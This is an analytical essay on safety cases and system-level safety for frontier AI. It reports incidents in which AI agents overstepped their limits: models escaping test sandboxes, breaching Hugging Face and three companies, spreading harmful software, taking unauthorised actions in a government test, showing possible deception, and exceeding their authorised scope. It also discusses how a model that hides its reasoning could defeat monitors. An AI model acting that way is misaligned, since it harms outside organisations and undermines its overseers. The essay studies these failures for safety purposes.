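Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt safety cases too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that these companies should be able to explain why developing or deploying their systems does not pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants an argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe as its conclusion. It has published sketches of such arguments and expects that a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

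McDermid and colleagues discuss four safety arguments that other researchers have proposed: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent one, the model can be trusted to behave as intended, or a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. The first argument depends on how hard and how skilfully testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities. McDermid and colleagues are most doubtful about the last, because two models trained on the same data may share blind spots.

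All four arguments have to account for the lack of a fixed environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes the deployment context in its definition of a safety case. A driverless car has a list of approved roads, but people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never considered. McDermid and colleagues report that the problem is hard even for an electric motor, because one carmaker may fit a single motor on the rear axle and another may fit one to each wheel. They also point out that safety engineers may allow one unsafe failure in a million operations, while attempts to get round a model's safeguards have succeeded in tens of percent of tests. Whether that success rate is acceptable depends on what the model is connected to and who is using it.

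### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

It is easier to argue that a training run is safe than that a public release is, because the run takes place on known computers, supervised by known staff, for a limited time. In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. In such a run, the model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

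Some of the proposed measures concern the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding the model for cheating and should track whether it recognises that it is being tested. Many other measures concern the model's surroundings. Developers should attack their own sandboxes, the closed computing environments in which agents work, to find gaps. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. If staff do not acknowledge a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

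The proposal also covers the organisation that runs the model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each be able to veto a training run. Managers responsible for the run should also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. This is partly in line with Leveson's view of safety as a property of the whole system, but the proposal covers only training, not later use of the model.

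To become a safety case, a list of precautions needs a claim to support, for example that no agent in the run can reach a computer outside the company, and an argument that the precautions are enough to make the claim true. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considered the proposal far better than existing practice but doubted that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Commenting separately on the guideline about risks that remain despite the precautions, thezvi worried about relying on a list of precautions.

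By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from training to use by employees, and another before release. At each stage the company judges whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. The company is right to judge the protections together, but they may not be independent. A model that learned to hide its reasoning could defeat both the tests of its behaviour and the monitor that reads its reasoning, much as damp could disable two interlocks in the same housing.

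OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. By the rule of three, 30,000 runs without a detected attempt put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the rate of detected attempts. If monitors notice only one attempt in ten, the limit on actual attempts is one in 1,000. In general it is about

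3/(n × d),

where n is the number of runs and d is the probability of detecting an attempt. The blogger welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

### What system cards describe

The public mostly learns about a frontier model's safety from its *system card*, a report the developer publishes with it. Despite the name, most of a system card usually describes the model, including what it can do in fields such as biology and hacking, how often it refuses harmful requests, and how well it resists attempts to trick it. System cards also describe safeguards that the developer controls. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5, for example, covers automated monitoring of conversations about biology and account bans. The cards contain much less about the hospitals and offices where people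 use the model, partly because the developer does not know most of them.

How much protection a refusal rate gives depends on the system around the model. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who can try 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting an answer. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, and the user cannot open another, the chance of getting an answer from the same model falls to about 5 percent.

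Attempts within a conversation may not be independent, since a user can gradually change the subject. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper, described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use. OpenAI had encountered a similar problem that summer with a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees who used the model saw failures that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company suspended access, then improved the model, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and gave users more control.

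David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argued that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe.

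Kroll and colleagues go further and count model-focused documentation among the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" that people perform without asking how they lead to safety. This is too harsh if someone uses the documentation. A hospital that knows how a model tends to fail can include those failures in its own hazard analysis, and McDermid and colleagues want developers to describe them in a form that makes this possible. For example, a developer could describe the general tendency to do worse on unfamiliar data as the specific risk that a car trained in France won't recognise German road signs.

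### Confirmation bias and counter-argument

Leveson has a more basic objection to safety cases. In a 2011 paper on their use in certification, she argued that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for reasons that it is, whereas a hazard analyst is supposed to look for ways it could hurt someone.

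One of Leveson's examples was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they missed the danger. He suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases". The accident supports Leveson's criticism, but it does not show how often safety cases fail in this way, because nobody holds an inquiry into a successful one.

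In their Assurance 2.0 approach, the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask the writers of a safety case to search for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. For the claim that a detector finds pedestrians at night, a defeater might be that all the night-time test images came from one well-lit city. The developer can respond by testing the detector on images from darker roads, restricting where the car drives, or openly accepting the remaining risk. The defeater and the response both stay in the safety case, so later readers can see what the developer considered.

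Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure they discuss is

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)),

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. It is 1 if the evidence could appear only when the claim is true, and 0 if the evidence is equally likely either way. Suppose a well-behaved model passes a safety test 95 percent of the time. If a badly behaved model passes 10 percent of the time, a pass scores 0.81. If the badly behaved model usually recognises the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass scores only 0.03, and the developer has learned almost nothing. Someone who looks only for confirmation sees the same passed test in both cases.

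This is a good answer to Leveson as long as people search seriously for defeaters. A team under pressure to release a product can choose weak ones that are easy to refute. McDermid and colleagues discuss a proposal in which the developer writes the safety case, a separate red team writes a risk case against it, and a regulator reads both. OpenAI's training guidelines include a milder version, in which people record their dissent by imagining how a run might go wrong. A separate team has less reason to protect the developer's schedule, but it needs enough access to the model and its safeguards to find objections the developer would prefer not to hear.

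## Whether safety can belong to a general-purpose model

A safety case must state how a system will be used and in what environment. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot fully do this, because customers choose the uses and build the systems around the model after its release. Some researchers conclude that nobody can judge such a model safe or unsafe on its own. Others reply that the model may still be the best part of the system to change. The dispute became more urgent in 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations during tests.

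### The context a model lacks

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with few exceptions, questions about AI safety have no meaning without a context. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary deadline reminder. The harm comes from the linked page, which the criminal never shows to the model that writes the email.

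Better training cannot teach a model to tell criminals from honest users if their requests look the same. If a marketing manager and a criminal send the same text, the model is equally likely to refuse either of them. Suppose one such request in 1,000 comes from a criminal. A model that refuses all of these requests turns away 999 honest users for every criminal, and a model that refuses half of them still helps half of the criminals.

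People can also hide the harmful part of a task from the model. A propagandist might ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of harmful websites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Developers who run a model on their own computers can also examine a whole account instead of one request. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a criminal, and a criminal is 1.1 times as likely as an honest user to send each of the requests seen from one account. After one request, the probability that the account belongs to a criminal is still about 0.1 percent. If 100 requests each add the same independent evidence, the odds grow by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and the probability rises to 93 percent. Narayanan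 and Kapoor consider such monitoring far easier than building safety into the model, though in 2024 developers had published little evidence of how well it worked.

They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so models should refuse to make them. Their essay originally listed sexual images made without a person's consent as another exception, but they withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect consent. A developer may still choose to block all nude images, because honest users lose much less from that than from a ban on emails. The correction suggests that training a model to refuse is worthwhile when honest users lose little, even if the model cannot distinguish good requests from bad ones.

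The essay is mainly about misuse and says its argument applies less strongly to accidents. The argument also weakens when one agent does the whole job. A chatbot may be given only the phishing email, but an agent that also builds the harmful page has most of the context it would need to refuse. A criminal could hide that context by dividing the work among several accounts, but that takes more effort.

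### Hazards without a defined use

A year earlier, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf had raised a related problem in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Engineers who design driverless cars specify the conditions in which a car may drive, such as road types and weather, and call this its operational design domain. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models lack any such description, and that they have so many possible applications that evaluating their risks is intractable. If a model had 50 kinds of use, ten kinds of user and ten sets of connected tools, an analyst who spent a week on each of the 5,000 combinations would need about a century to assess them all.

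Khlaaf proposes defining an operational domain for each application and analysing hazards within it. She recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, the current edition of the standard that grew out of the missile programs, because methods meant for random hardware failures miss design faults.

She also objects to treating alignment as safety. In her terms, alignment is a requirement, since it states what people want the system to do. Safety concerns the harm a system can do even while it meets its requirements. Leveson made this point in 1986, and it applies equally to a model that follows its developer's intentions perfectly. But a hazard analysis can produce a requirement on the model, just as engineers who analyse a car's hazards can require its detector to find pedestrians at 50 metres. One such requirement could be "The agent must not exceed its permissions", which would be useful in an accounting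 office as well as a laboratory. Engineers can therefore start on some hazards before anyone has listed the model's uses, because those hazards recur across so many of them.

Kroll and colleagues extended the system view in 2026 to models that seem to do everything themselves. They argue that treating a large model as a single component only groups many components, inputs and human decisions together, even though it appears to leave fewer interactions to analyse. They also point out that a better component can increase harm. For example, a model that classifies people more accurately can make surveillance more effective.

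Kroll and colleagues go further than Narayanan and Kapoor by rejecting questions about risk "from AI" itself, or from hypothetical future inventions, especially when such questions distract from systems already in use. This may be a sensible priority for a hospital choosing software today, but it is too restrictive as a general rule because it discourages people from asking how much a model's own tendencies contribute to an accident. They define an AI system to include incentives, culture and political forces, so the model is always only one factor among many, though it could still be the easiest to change.

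### Changing the model

Cullen O'Keefe made a similar point in May 2024, in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with parts of their essay but meant his title more practically, as a claim that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model and sometimes by changing the system or the conditions of its use. He thought that choosing between these options takes skill and that blanket statements ruling one out do not help.

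The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people usually can't judge safety by looking at the model alone, but they do not call work on the model useless. Their view is compatible with O'Keefe's claim that changing the model can make people safer. For example, correcting the Therac-25's data-entry error made the machine safer, although nobody could have judged it safe by reading the corrected code.

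The number of products built on a model affects where a safeguard should go. Suppose 10,000 companies each build a product on the same model, which sometimes reveals private data. If each company has to install its own filter and 95 percent do, 500 products remain exposed. A change to the model could reach all 10,000 products, but any mistake in the change would reach them too. The model's developer also has to choose one rule for everyone, while a company can adapt its filter to its own customers. Changing the model therefore makes most sense for behaviour that hardly any customer wants.

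### Weights that nobody can recall

Released weights complicate both positions. A model's weights are the adjustable numbers set by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests. Others publish them, so anyone can copy the model and run it privately. Once that happens, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, close an account or switch the model off.

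Suppose misuse of a model causes harm at a steady rate, the developer discovers the problem after three months, and people would otherwise use the model for three years. If the developer hosts the model and stops the misuse immediately, the harm lasts three months. If the weights are public, the harm can last the full three years, 12 times as long. Defenders may shorten that period by improving their protections, but the developer cannot end it.

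Users can also train a published model further and try to remove its refusals. After publication, the developer controls neither the trained refusals nor the safeguards around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this difference between closed and published models when they write that developers can try to block nude images within the model, "at least for closed models". Before publication, the developer can still decide what the model is able to do and whether to publish it. Both decisions concern the model, even though the amount of harm still depends on what people do with it.

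Narayanan and Kapoor suggest basing the decision to publish a model on its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. If criminals can already do something easily, another model that helps them do it adds little risk. They and a group of colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding flaws in software, and substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent.

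The judgement about software flaws may no longer hold. By 2026, closed models were breaking into real companies during tests. These incidents show how quickly an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date, though they don't show what open models can do. A developer can repeat the estimate every few months for a hosted model and act on the result, but once the weights are published, it can only use a new estimate to warn other people.

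### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues offer a way to combine the two approaches. They call work on the general-purpose model *upstream* safety and analysis of a product in its setting *downstream* safety. In downstream analysis, an ability is not a hazard in itself, since an agent that can obtain more computing power might use it to draw cats or to search for signs of cancer.

McDermid and colleagues still think developers should consider what a model can do. Aircraft engineers use the term *particular risk* for an event whose effects spread far beyond the part that fails. An engine that bursts, for example, can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. McDermid and colleagues suggest treating the theft of a model's weights and abilities such as automated hacking in the same way. These could cause harm in many places, so an analyst working on one product may never see the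 whole danger.

The proposed safety case has separate but connected parts. The first covers the general-purpose model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, the second a model trained for a particular purpose, the third the complete system, including human oversight, and the fourth ethical questions such as fairness and privacy. A maritime regulator could then examine a model that plans ships' voyages, while a national AI regulator looked at dangers that cross industries, such as every transport booking system failing at once.

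This division is reasonable because neither regulator could do the whole job. The maritime regulator has no authority over the model's other uses, and the AI regulator knows little about ships. But the proposal has no worked example, and McDermid and colleagues say the methods for connecting the parts still need research.

### What an agent can reach

In 1986, Leveson started from the premise that software can do damage only through the equipment it controls or the people who act on its output. This is still strictly true of an AI agent, which needs a computer or a person to carry out its commands. But engineers also relied on the premise to limit their work. The designers of the Therac-25 could list everything its program controlled, including the beam, the magnets and the turntable, and the program could not gain control of another machine.

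An agent connected to the internet can open an account, install software or ask a stranger for help. Its user can also connect it to a company's email long after the developer has finished testing it. The set of tools and systems it can reach therefore grows while it is in use, partly through its own actions. An analyst can still consider the worst case, but that may include any computer that accepts a connection.

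Under a common approach to regulation, a company builds a product, tests it, and releases it only if it passes. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argued that this approach is a poor fit for advanced AI. He expected such AI to seek more influence than its developers had given it, so it could cause harm during testing, before anyone decided to release it.

Korzekwa also doubted that tests would reliably reveal later behaviour. In one experiment he cites, a researcher tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment and removing the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop reproducing when they received them. Korzekwa's examples came mostly from games and simulations, so his claim about escapes was a forecast when he made it.

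In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. According to Anthropic's summary, they had exploited a previously unknown flaw. This differs from the random failure of an interlock. Suppose one command in a million would exploit a flaw in a barrier. A program that sends 1,000 random commands has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. An agent that reads each response before choosing its next command may have a much better chance, so the barrier's record with ordinary software is weak evidence of how well it will contain the agent.

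### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that the company found six runs in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models had been told to find hidden data on a fictional network, in exercises run by an outside company, Irregular.

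The test setup contributed a great deal to the breaches. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) adds that the instructions set no limits on where to look for the data, and that neither company noticed the open connection until July. The earliest incidents happened in April, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic had also switched off its released models' safeguards against hacking, as is usual in such tests.

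In terms of Leveson's accident theory, each agent had an incorrect model of the process it was acting on. A closed connection would have prevented all three incidents however the AI model tended to act, which is good evidence for the system view.

But the models did not all behave alike. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that it had reached a real system, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In two of its four runs, it noted in its reasoning that the company appeared real but concluded that it must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model "went to extensive lengths" to do so.

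The difference suggests that a disposition can limit harm even when the model has been given false information. An agent can stop when the evidence contradicts its instructions without knowing the whole context. However, the comparison was not controlled, because the models faced different situations. The overall rate of six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, does not help much either, because it combines different models, tasks and opportunities to reach a real target.

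Anthropic said it had found no evidence that any of the models was "pursuing a goal of its own". That may be correct, and it makes the incidents less alarming than a deliberate escape would be. But an agent can also cause an accident by pursuing its assigned goal too far, and the organisations whose systems the models entered needed protection from that.

A later review brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the problem lay in the supply chain for tests rather than in four independent model failures. The shared partner explains why the models could reach the internet, but not why one of them stopped and another went on. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.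 Until it reports, most of the evidence about the models' reasoning comes from Anthropic, which made them.

### One test, several models

A test by the British government's AI Security Institute allows a better comparison, because it gave several models similar tasks. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran 122 attempts at hacking challenges. It found that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the attempts. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

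*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute tested seven models, so the other five took no such action. The most serious incident was an attempt to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

The agents' environment again made the actions possible. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters against misuse. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had continued over several days. Faster monitoring or more restricted internet access could have prevented some of the actions without any change to the models.

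The concentration of unauthorised actions in one model points to something about that model. The number of runs per model matters here, and the only available figure comes from the news site AlgeriaTech, which reports that Mythos 5 took part in 43 of the 122 runs. If this is correct, and each run used one model, Mythos 5 was responsible for eight or nine of the ten runs with unauthorised actions. That is about one in five of its runs, compared with one or two of the 79 runs by the other six models.

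If all the models were equally likely to misbehave and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for eight or more of the ten actions in only about one in 280 such tests. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because Mythos 5 was chosen for the calculation after it turned out to have the most actions, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Mythos 5 may have behaved differently because it was more willing to go beyond its task or because it was able to get further, and the counts of runs and actions can't distinguish these explanations. A weaker model with the same tendencies might have given up before it reached a real target. To separate willingness from ability, researchers would have to give equally capable models the same opportunities, or measure how often each model declined an action it was able to take.

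The institute also reported "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. If further study confirms that the behaviours were deceptive, the finding will matter beyond these tests, because deception can defeat several safeguards at once.

### A release that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI treated this behaviour as sufficient reason to withhold the model from everyone, regardless of customer or product, as one would expect from O'Keefe's position.

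An agent's scope still depends on its instructions and permissions, so the finding describes the model in relation to its surroundings. But nearly every customer who gives an agent a task also sets some limit on it, so a tendency to ignore limits is dangerous in far more settings than a tendency to misread French road signs.

The news report does not show how much the test conditions contributed. If the instructions were ambiguous, clearer ones might remove much of the problem. If the model exceeded clear limits that it could restate correctly, its dispositions would explain more of what happened. Running an earlier model under the same conditions would help distinguish these explanations, because the instructions alone could not account for a difference between the two models.

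OpenAI did not have to settle this question before acting. Withholding a model works whether the fault lies in the model, its safeguards or how the two interact, as long as the weights stay on the company's own computers. It does not protect anyone from what the model does during testing, when the July incidents happened.
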